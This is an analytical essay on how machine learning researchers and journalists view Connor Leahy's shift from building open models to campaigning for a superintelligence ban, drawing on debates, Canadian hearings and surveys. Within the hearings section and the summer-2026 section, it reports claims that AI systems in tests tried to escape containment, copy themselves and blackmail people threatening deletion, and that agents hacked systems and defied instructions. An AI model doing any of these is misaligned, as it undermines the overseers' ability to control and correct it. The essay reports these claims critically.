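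Early in 2024 Leahy debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which has a largely technical audience, billed Leahy as the "world's second-most famous AI doomer" in its episode *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. "Doomer" is a usually insulting word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

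The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, had introduced him very differently. In its *Episode 3*, apparently from 2022, the host called him one of the founders of EleutherAI and the head of a startup doing interesting research on safety. The two introductions are weak evidence that he had gone from a builder to a doomer in two years, because the later podcast was advertising a fight between two camps and introduced Verdon by his movement too.

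Both debates ran to an hour or more, so a passing jibe or compliment could easily have gone unnoticed. The debates are good evidence that two technically able people thought Leahy worth arguing with, but weaker evidence of his technical credibility, because the argument with Verdon was about policy, institutions and human values, which people can debate without having trained a model. One viewer of the Verdon debate, who sympathised with some of each side's views, had hoped to hear new arguments against developing AI at full speed, but after an hour called the debate "insufferable".

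The most distinguished panel Leahy has sat on was at Davos in early 2024. Imagination in Action's *World Stage*, the organiser's own page, lists four "AI leaders": Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Daniela Rus, who runs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory; Stuart Russell; and Leahy. Max Tegmark moderated. Leahy was the only one of the five without a doctorate, so the organisers clearly did not think that this, or his campaigning, disqualified him. However, Tegmark and Russell had both signed the pause letter, and a campaigner is an obvious choice for a panel on safeguards. Forbes named LeCun in the headline of its report and referred to the rest of the panel as "and others". There is no known remark about Leahy by LeCun, Rus or Russell, from that day or later.

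Nora Belrose was leading interpretability research at EleutherAI, which Leahy co-founded, when she gave the interview in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024). She discussed her method for erasing a chosen concept from a neural network, then argued against the idea that a sufficiently powerful AI would pursue dangerous goals of its own. Leahy's campaign depends on something close to that idea, so she disagreed with him about the central question, but she is not known to have commented on him.

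Stella Biderman's policy views are also hard to reconcile with Leahy's. In her statement to the Senate forum, she warned of the "perils" of a continued trend towards secrecy and private control. EleutherAI still holds that the employees of a few companies should not be the only people deciding the future of AI. Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, by contrast, asked Canadian MPs in 2025 to limit the open release of models, since nobody can take a model back afterwards. Leahy's technical standing rests largely on having released models openly, so his former colleagues could attack him for wanting to restrict the kind of work he became known for.

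Biderman had at least one opportunity to defend Leahy or join in criticism of him, and she did neither. In an online discussion some time after September 2023, a grantmaker complained that Leahy, while seeking money for EleutherAI, had given people the wrong reason for a fund's refusal. Biderman replied that she and Belrose had found another funder, Open Philanthropy, very easy to deal with, and that it had recommended $2.6 million over three years for their interpretability research.

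| Person | Occasion | Response to Leahy or to his argument |
|---|---|---|
| George Hotz | Debate, 2023 | Argued with him directly |
| Guillaume Verdon | Debate, early 2024 | Argued with him directly |
| Yann LeCun | Davos panel, early 2024 | Shared the panel; no known remark about him |
| Daniela Rus | Davos panel, early 2024 | Shared the panel; no known remark about him |
| Stuart Russell | Davos panel, early 2024 | Shared the panel; no known remark about him |
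| Nora Belrose | Podcast interview, November 2024 | Disputed the general argument; no known remark about him |
| Stella Biderman | Senate forum and online comment, 2023 or later | Argued for open research; no known remark about his campaign |

Seven people are far too few to represent a field, and only two of them debated Leahy one to one. Even if half of all researchers would call him an activist in such a debate, there would be a one in four chance that neither of two opponents did. The other five had less occasion to mention him.

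Their silence also has several possible explanations. LeCun may never have thought about who built GPT-Neo, which would fit the argument that Leahy had little standing of his own to lose. That can't explain Biderman's silence, because she worked with him for years, but she may have been polite or had nothing to gain by criticising a co-founder of her own organisation. Researchers can also stop regarding someone as a colleague without announcing it.

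According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "a doomer" and suggested that he was intellectually dishonest, morally corrupt or convinced of his own superiority. Amodei runs one of the companies that build the most capable models, so even people with recent technical success can evidently be called doomers. LeCun's complaint was that Amodei kept building the thing he feared. Critics could make a milder version of that complaint about Leahy while Conjecture was developing language models, but they have had much less basis for it since the company closed.

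### What journalists called them

In 2023 and early 2024, headlines usually gave Leahy a title that made his warnings sound authoritative:

- **March 2023.** Sifted, which covers European startups: "the man trying to stop an AI apocalypse".
- **May 2023.** CNN: "Artificial Intelligence expert".
- **October 2023.** The Guardian: "tech boss".
- **Early 2024.** Time: "Researcher".
- **April 2024.** Fortune: "AI researcher".

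The Guardian's label is the least flattering to Leahy as a scientist, but it was accurate, since he ran a technology company. It also made the story more striking, because a warning that the British government's AI summit would achieve little sounds more surprising from a boss than from a campaigner. Leahy was already campaigning with ControlAI for a pause by then, yet Fortune still called him a researcher six months later.

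These labels are poor evidence of what researchers thought. An editor who wants readers to take a quotation seriously will choose the most impressive accurate description, whether or not anyone in machine learning would use it. None of the five headlines mentions EleutherAI, probably because few general readers would recognise the name.

By late 2025 much of the argument was about the campaigners as a group. David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) described this as a theory that a network of effective altruist billionaires was behind a $1 billion plot. If rich donors paid for the distrust, it hardly matters whether a particular campaigner can train a model. Sacks was also a political opponent of regulation and not a machine learning researcher,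 so his hostility is weak evidence about the campaigners' technical standing.

In April 2026, The Washington Post published an article on the campaigners' push to reach a mass audience, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). According to the article, donors had paid for about a decade for efforts to persuade universities, think tanks and governments, but campaign groups were now recruiting people with large audiences on YouTube and TikTok, some of whom had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. The article features ControlAI prominently and presents its founder, Andrea Miotti, as its representative. Leahy, who had joined ControlAI's staff the month before, does not appear.

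ControlAI had good reason to seek help from YouTubers. The videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. A sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, received slightly more. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, accepted the sponsorship but told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

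Sensational titles may damage campaigners' credibility more with researchers than with the public. One of the collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said a video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but a researcher who had read the paper might well resent the emphasis. It would be unfair to blame Leahy for this, since the channel is Spartz's and not ControlAI's, but people who lump campaigners together may do so anyway.

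The Post also reported, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Four days earlier, Leahy had told a Canadian Senate committee that experts who put superintelligence more than ten years away were now rare. Both statements can be true, since a researcher may expect very capable AI soon without expecting it to kill anyone. But the Post and Leahy cited expert opinion in support of very different levels of alarm, and only survey evidence can show which is closer to what researchers believe.

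### Two hearings in Ottawa

Leahy testified to two Canadian parliamentary committees within five months, and he mentioned EleutherAI only at the later hearing.

On 1 December 2025, Leahy and Alfour appeared before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. The chair introduced them as Conjecture's chief executive and chief technology officer, according to the official transcript, *Evidence* (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). Leahy called himself an expert on catastrophic threats from AI, the head of an AI safety research firm and an adviser to ControlAI. Alfour added that he had helped found ControlAI. Leahy later said both men were "technologists by background", but he gave no examples of their technical work.

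Leahy and Alfour relied heavily on other people's authority. Both quoted the one-sentence 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Leahy cited Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work, which Leahy thought was too high, and Alfour cited Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. This makes sense before a committee of non-specialists, who can't assess the code behind GPT-Neo but can easily understand that a Nobel laureate like Hinton is worried.

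Seven MPs asked questions, and none of them tested either man's expertise. They asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped, what to do about Russia and China, and whether the government had its priorities right. Linda Lapointe found the testimony "very disturbing". Luc Thériault, of the Bloc Québécois, called it "quite compelling" and asked whether growing computing power left less time than people thought, which he described as a slightly more technical question. Abdelhaq Sari described the presentations as more factual than alarming, though he doubted that countries would reach an agreement.

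When an MP asked Leahy how to improve Canada's AI safety institute, he said he had no personal experience of it. He recommended having some technical capacity in government to give non-partisan advice, and warned that experts' judgement might suffer if they were offered lucrative jobs or tied their identity to technology being good. He said the same of people whose identity depends on technology being bad, and a sceptic could fairly apply that warning to a full-time campaigner.

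By the Senate hearing on 15 April 2026, Conjecture had closed and Leahy was ControlAI's US director. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records him telling the transport and communications committee that he had previously been chief executive of Conjecture and "the head of the open source research collective EleutherAI". He probably added his past roles because his job had changed. In December, his position at a research firm had been enough to suggest technical experience, but in April he needed his past to show that he was more than a lobbyist. With only two hearings to compare, the difference could also be due to how much time he had or who drafted the speech.

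Nobody mentioned EleutherAI again. Six senators asked him about the motives of superintelligent systems, AI that polices other AI, rogue states, international support and whether engaging with AI was better than avoiding it. He answered the question about policing by saying that "in my technical opinion" no adequate efforts existed. Most of the other questions called for expertise that work on language models could not provide. In answer to one of them, he said that countries should reserve a right of self-defence against anyone building superintelligence, as they would with weapons of mass destruction.

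The senator chairing the hearing called Leahy's opening "quite a sobering introduction" and later joked that he needed a blood pressure pill. Senator Dawn Arnold found it all "somewhat panic-inducing". Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law testifying beside Leahy, said he was terrifying her too, even though she worked in the area. She also took the threats he described as a reason to rule out some uses of AI altogether instead of just managing their risks.

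Only Paula Simons brushed the argument aside. She said "I don't believe in the Butlerian Jihad", a reference to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and directed her questions to Laidlaw. This was the closest anyone at the two hearings came to dismissing a campaigner, but she rejected his position and did not comment on his qualifications.

At a hearing, politicians rather than researchers question the witness. Leahy told the senators that, in tests, AI systems had tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers and blackmail people who threatened to delete them. He said this behaviour had developed "purely spontaneously". A machine learning researcher might have asked how often it happened and how far the testers had set up the situation to produce it. Senator Donna Dasko asked how such systems would gain political control in a democracy, which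 was a reasonable question for a politician but assumed that his technical claim was true.

One exchange did involve a technical judgement. Senator Chantal Petitclerc asked about Hinton's suggestion of giving AI something like a maternal instinct, which sounded to her like science fiction. Leahy agreed. He praised Hinton warmly but said the proposal was not feasible in the near future, because scientists understand human emotion and the brain even less well than they understand AI. He was willing to disagree with the most eminent scientist on his own side, and he gave a reason that other researchers could examine.

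A few days later, The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026), apparently about this testimony, attributed the demand for a ban to a "committee witness" in its headline. The phrase is neutral, but the standing it gives the speaker comes from being invited to testify, not from having built AI models.

### How ControlAI presents its people

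ControlAI emphasizes EleutherAI more than Leahy did at either hearing. In its biography of him, ControlAI attributes his early prominence to "founding EleutherAI", which it says built the first open-source large language models. That overstates EleutherAI's role, since OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 before EleutherAI existed. The biography also leaves out his co-founders, Sid Black and Leo Gao.

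A researcher who knows the history would notice both points, though neither matters much to a television producer. A slightly inflated account of a real achievement could do more harm among researchers than a modest one. There's no sign that this account has done such harm, or that many researchers have read it.

In Canada, ControlAI relies on a more conventional credential. It introduces Samuel Buteau, who leads its Canadian work, as an AI researcher with more than ten years in academia and industry. He was previously a senior safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked directly with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is one of the most respected researchers in the field and Canada's best-known voice on AI risk, so Canadian politicians would probably know his name even if they had never heard of EleutherAI.

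Buteau's role suggests that some researchers are willing to move from a leading academic institute to a campaign, and that the campaign thinks politicians will value their training. It doesn't show what Buteau's former colleagues think of the move. He is also a poor comparison for Leahy because, unlike Leahy, he was not an outsider.

The campaign has had some success with politicians. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence, under which countries would promise not to build it and check on one another. Its named supporters include three individual MPs, senators Colin Deacon and Kim Pate, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. Thériault, who had found Leahy and Alfour compelling, belongs to the Bloc. Neither senator had questioned Leahy in April, so the list doesn't show how well his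 testimony was received.

Leahy told the Senate committee that his British colleagues had won the support of more than 100 members of Parliament for binding rules. In his experience, the main obstacle was that most politicians had never heard of the danger, and few objected once they had. Campaigners are likely to remember the friendly meetings more than the hostile ones, but the demand has certainly spread to the US Congress, where the Sanders–Casar bill proposed a permanent ban in September 2026.

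None of this support depends on whether Leahy can still follow machine learning research. Politicians in Ottawa might find his testimony persuasive while researchers ignore him, or the reverse. But political success gives researchers more reason to care what he says, because a ban would affect their work, and that could improve their opinion of him or make it much worse.

### The summer of 2026 and Jacob Coxon

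In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began to cause trouble outside laboratory tests. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) pointed readers to a report on agents hacking systems without human input. In late September the New York Post reported that AI companies had recorded "tens of thousands" of potential safety incidents. Leahy said publicly that month that different models had been observed "doing things they were told not to do", and asked whether some of it was criminal.

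The incidents fit what he and Alfour had been saying. Alfour had told the House committee in December 2025 that existing systems could hack and sometimes broke containment. Researchers who had thought this exaggerated had reason to reconsider. But they did not have to accept the rest of the argument, because an agent that can break into a computer is far less capable than a system that no country could control.

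It is unclear whether the incidents changed how researchers speak about campaigners. The best evidence would be public descriptions of Leahy by the same researcher from before and after the summer, but none of the seven people in the table is known to have given both. A difference in tone between two researchers could just reflect their different opinions.

The clearest change came in the reception of an industry insider, Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Leahy had attempted a vastly smaller version of this work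 as a student in 2019.

Coxon, an engineer who had just left one of the leading laboratories, mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Leahy, an advocate whose best-known models were years old, had given Canadian MPs the same warning nine months earlier. He told them that by the time an AI was good enough to improve on itself, it might already be too late.

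Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives 6.1 million for the post that Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers, wrote on leaving the company in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Fortune counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior and better credentialed than Coxon had made the same argument, and attributed the difference to reach and to a public that was readier to listen.

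Coxon's audience was roughly nineteen times the size of Leike's, even though Leike had stronger credentials, so something else must explain the difference. The summer's incidents are an obvious candidate. Coxon's lack of a financial stake may also have helped. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating what the company could do. People who suspect that talk of extinction is a way of advertising powerful products therefore had less reason to distrust him.

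Journalists also described Coxon respectfully. Huamani called him a researcher and Axios called him a whistleblower. Nolan (2026) called him a researcher in the headline of *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* and an engineer in the opening sentence. "Whistleblower" is generous, because it usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon's post mainly reported what people in the industry believe. The word implies inside knowledge, which Leahy has never been able to claim about Anthropic or OpenAI.

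At least one colleague seems to have responded to the substance of Coxon's warnings. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. This is closer to how researchers treat a peer than any response Leahy is known to have received. But an alignment lead is among the people in the industry most likely to share Coxon's fears, and a former colleague is easier to agree with than a campaigner who wants to make part of the company's work illegal.

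The comparison with Leahy is suggestive, but the two men differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of campaigning. Coxon had recent experience, a famous employer and very good timing, and he had visibly given up money. He was also announcing a resignation rather than representing an organisation that was trying to get a bill passed. Any of these differences could explain a warmer reception, whatever researchers think of campaigning.

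Jeffrey Ladish is further along a similar path. He left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and founded a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He later decided that the field had enough research and needed people to explain it. By April 2026 he had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders. When the Post described him gliding onto a stage on inline skates to advise content creators, it still mentioned Anthropic straight away. Ladish told the audience that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher.

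## Whom machine learning researchers say they find credible

Nobody seems to have asked a sample of machine learning researchers what they think of a colleague who takes up campaigning. Researchers have rated texts about AI risk, given interviews about it and answered several large surveys. But none of these studies varies or measures the messenger's campaigning, so none bears directly on Leahy's standing. They are more useful for working out why researchers respond coolly to a warning about AI. Researchers may doubt the messenger's credentials, dislike how the text is written, or disagree with its conclusion.

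### Eight texts and 28 readers

The most relevant study is *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), a small pilot by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Collin Burns. They randomly selected researchers who had papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021. As part of a longer paid survey, about 28 of these researchers read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

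| Overall preference | Author | Position at the time | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | Third |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Postdoctoral fellow, not an AI researcher | Seventh |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Machine learning professor | In the opening pair |
| 4 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Eighth |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | AI professor | In the opening pair |
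| 6 | Paul Christiano | Head of an alignment nonprofit | Sixth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grantmaker | Fifth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at a grantmaker | Fourth |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience. Such material tended to come from machine learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. In written comments, participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and complained of speculation and an emphasis on fear. This might seem encouraging for someone like Leahy, who had at least trained large models.

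Credentials only partly explain the ranking. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second, and Christiano came sixth despite his strong technical record. Gates's talk was about what other machine learning researchers thought of AI risk, which may have interested this audience more than anyone's credentials did.

Researchers' disagreement with the conclusions would explain the ranking at least as well. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Cotra and Carlsmith, who ranked lowest, probably argue for that risk most directly. Participants also agreed most with Steinhardt and least with Cotra and Carlsmith. The study may therefore have measured how much each author asked readers to accept, and someone campaigning for a ban asks them to accept a lot.

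Everyone read the pieces in the same order, which may also have affected the results. The three least popular pieces came one after another in the middle. Readers annoyed by Carlsmith may have been less patient with Cotra, who makes a similar case. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because Gates and Schulman came later and did better.

The sample is also too small to separate neighbours in the list. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29 percent of the time. (The calculation treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, so it is only approximate.)

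Participants could see who had written each piece. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, a commenter proposed swapping the names so that Cotra's essay would be attributed to a well-known machine learning researcher. Any rise in the essay's score would then be due to the name. Gates agreed that status and perceived expertise seemed important, but doubted that the two of them would have the time, the money or enough access to researchers to test this.

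### Interviews and a randomised reading

Gates had already tried longer conversations in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers and presenting them with arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Nearly all the researchers were chosen at random from people who had submitted work to two of the same conferences. The *AI Risk Discussions* website holds 83 of the transcripts. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

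An outsider to machine learning can apparently change some researchers' minds about AI risk. The interview invitation asked about AI's benefits and risks and what researchers would like their colleagues to believe, without mentioning AI safety. But Gates reported a very low response rate, which skewed the sample towards friendly people. Every interviewee also heard the arguments from Gates, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a famous engineer or a campaigner would have done better or worse.

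Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to an experiment by randomising what people read. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one of the leading conferences, and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. Each participant read one of four texts:

- an argument by Russell about the difficulty of aligning advanced AI;
- a warning about dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems;
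- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI;
- a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Participants then rated how plausible and convincing they found the text. Russell's text scored highest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. If ratings on the five-point scale varied about as much as the survey's other answers, a sample of this size could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full point. The results are therefore consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one.

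Even a clear win for Russell would have been hard to interpret, because the four pieces differed in author, style and conclusion all at once. Of the four authors, Joy comes closest to being a campaigner. He was an accomplished engineer, and his 2000 essay argued for giving up some dangerous lines of research. But a low score for Joy could have come from his age, his prose or his subject, which was mostly not AI.

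The written complaints were mostly about evidence and style. One participant, asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extending a trend line into the future. Neither mentioned the author's qualifications, although the published comments are only a selection.

Unfamiliar ideas may also have put researchers off. In Field's sample, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing such arguments, but the evidence for this is modest. Knowing the term had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The causation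 could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

### What a campaigner's audience already believes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its largest survey in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, 15 percent of those invited. One question, which comes close to the matter of credibility, was how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 researchers who got this question, 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17 percent chose "not much" or "hardly at all".

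A campaigner without a current research job therefore starts at a disadvantage with many researchers, who may assume that he has misunderstood the technology. An earlier technical record might help him, because it is evidence that he understands at least how models work. But the question was about "people" in general, and respondents may have been thinking of their relatives or journalists. In another survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) similarly found that researchers tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, in which worry about a technology comes from not knowing enough about it.

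Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of the same researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey also summarised Russell's argument that a very capable AI might do exactly what people ask and still produce results they never wanted. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Respondents saw only Russell's version, so their answers can't show how they would have received the argument from Leahy.

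These answers differ from both the Washington Post's account of expert opinion in April 2026 and the one Leahy gave Canadian senators that month. Researchers took the danger more seriously than the Post implied, though the survey didn't ask whether they thought it imminent. They also expected very capable AI later than the ten years Leahy gave. Their combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, and superintelligence is a higher bar than that. The date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, so Leahy's claim may have been nearer the truth by the time he made it. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

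Researchers' answers look very different when a survey asks for a single main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses come to about 4 percent of the people invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use and 5 percent named hype.

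The two surveys can be reconciled, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also found concern spread across many risks. Each expert chose three risks out of 24 for 2025 to 2030, and only 27 percent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. A campaigner who talks mostly about extinction may therefore seem to have odd priorities, even to researchers who accept that it could happen.

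The surveyor's reputation can also affect who answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would exaggerate researchers' concern.

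AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent. AI Impacts also found that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. This is the only evidence here that comes from varying the messenger, and it suggests that the name made little difference. But agreeing to fill in a paid questionnaire requires much less trust in someone than taking their technical opinion seriously.

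### Support for a pause or a ban

No one seems to have directly asked machine learning researchers in a survey whether they support a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Five percent chose "much slower" and 30 percent "somewhat slower", while 39 percent wanted faster progress and 27 percent the current speed. The answer choices did not include stopping, and someone could want slower progress without wanting a law to enforce it.

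Field did offer "We should never build AGI" as an answer, defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other options were to build it eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Even safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and there was little agreement within or between professional groups. Wanting a delay of uncertain length is compatible with a pause, but not with the permanent ban in the Sanders bill.

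The American public has answered more direct questions:

- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67 percent of 1,509 adults in favour and 16 percent opposed in the summer of 2025. The pause was to last until stronger regulations were in place.
- The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults. In the institute's announcement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.
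- In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the pause and ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Verasight began its question with "Some experts have proposed", which attributed the idea to a credible source before respondents judged it. They might have answered differently if the wording had been "some activists".

A campaigner's audiences are an even poorer guide to what researchers think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before anyone had spoken. AI researchers had averaged 16.2 percent on a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and date may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried.

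### Safety researchers on mistakes in outreach

Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) came closest to recording opinions of actual campaigners. McLean, of FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked about "any big mistakes the AI safety community has made". He chose them partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the counts below are not estimates for the whole field.

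Six of the 17 thought AI safety could communicate better with the wider world, and four thought some voices pushed views that were too extreme or weird. One concern was that PauseAI might put people off by leaning further into protest. David Krueger, an academic, disagreed and thought safety researchers were too frightened of sensational language, which attracts attention.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, criticised Leahy's company, Conjecture, by name. He thought it was doing outreach badly because it opposed proposals he considered sensible on the grounds that they didn't go far enough. His example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pioneered these policies, so Hubinger had a stake in them. His complaint was about Conjecture's position, not its staff's understanding of machine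 learning.

Three interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause, and one supported it. Nora Belrose, then at EleutherAI, argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push other research to places with looser rules and make progress more abrupt once it ended. Her objections are to the pause itself, so she could have raised them however credible its advocates were.

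Nine of the 17 also thought the case for AI risk relied too much on certain theoretical arguments, much as the machine learning researchers in 2022 had disliked philosophical texts. These nine worked on safety themselves and took the danger seriously, so their complaint can't just be a polite way of rejecting the conclusion. It is the best evidence that the style of an argument matters separately from its conclusion. There is no comparable evidence that separates the effect of credentials from other factors. McLean reports objections to Conjecture and PauseAI over policy and tone, but doesn't report anyone calling their staff technically weak.

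### An experiment on machine learning researchers

The name-swapping proposal could become a test of campaigning with a few changes. Researchers would read the same short text by the same author, and chance would decide which biography came with it. Each biography would begin with the same achievement, such as helping to build a well-known open language model in 2021 without a doctorate, and end differently:

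| Version | What the author does now |
|---|---|
| Active researcher | Still publishes machine learning research |
| Quiet | Stopped publishing in 2022 and runs an ordinary software company |
| Advocate | Stopped publishing in 2022 and briefs politicians on banning superintelligence |
| Activist | Stopped publishing in 2022 and organises rallies for the same ban |
| Opposing campaigner | Stopped publishing in 2022 and campaigns against AI regulation |

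The quiet version supplies the comparable colleague who is so hard to find in real life:

fading = (rating of active researcher) − (rating of quiet author)

penalty = (rating of quiet author) − (rating of advocate or activist)

Readers would be objecting to campaigning itself if they marked down campaigners on both sides equally, but they would more likely be objecting to the ban if they marked down only the people who wanted it.

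Half the participants should read a technical note unrelated to policy, such as a test of an interpretability method, and the other half should read an argument for a ban. A lower rating for the advocate's technical note would be strong evidence that participants had reclassified the advocate, because the note would be the same in every version. Participants should give separate ratings for the author's old model, present competence and judgement about risk. They should then say whether they would ask the author to review a paper and whether they would call the author a researcher or an activist.

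The study would have to be much larger than the 2022 pilot. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent threshold:

people per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The pilot's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale would then take about 215 people per version, or 1,075 in all. At the 2023 survey's response rate of 15 percent, that would require about 7,200 invitations. Paying each respondent $50, as AI Impacts has done, would cost around $54,000. Detecting the same difference in the technical note alone would double the sample size, invitations and cost. This is expensive, but AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023.

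Using an invented author would require deceiving the participants and telling them afterwards. The study could avoid this by using a real text by Leahy, with a true biography that either mentions ControlAI or stops at EleutherAI. But participants who recognised his name would already know about the campaign, so the study would have to record who recognised it. Their answers could be the most interesting, though their knowledge of the campaign would not have been randomly assigned.

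## Experiments on scientists who campaign

Communication researchers and psychologists have run experiments like the one just proposed, but in theirs, members of the public judge climate or environmental scientists. Participants read a short, invented description of a scientist and are randomly assigned a version in which the scientist campaigns or one in which the scientist does not. The versions are otherwise much the same, so a difference in ratings should come from the campaigning. The results range from a slight gain in credibility to a substantial loss.

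### Posts and articles

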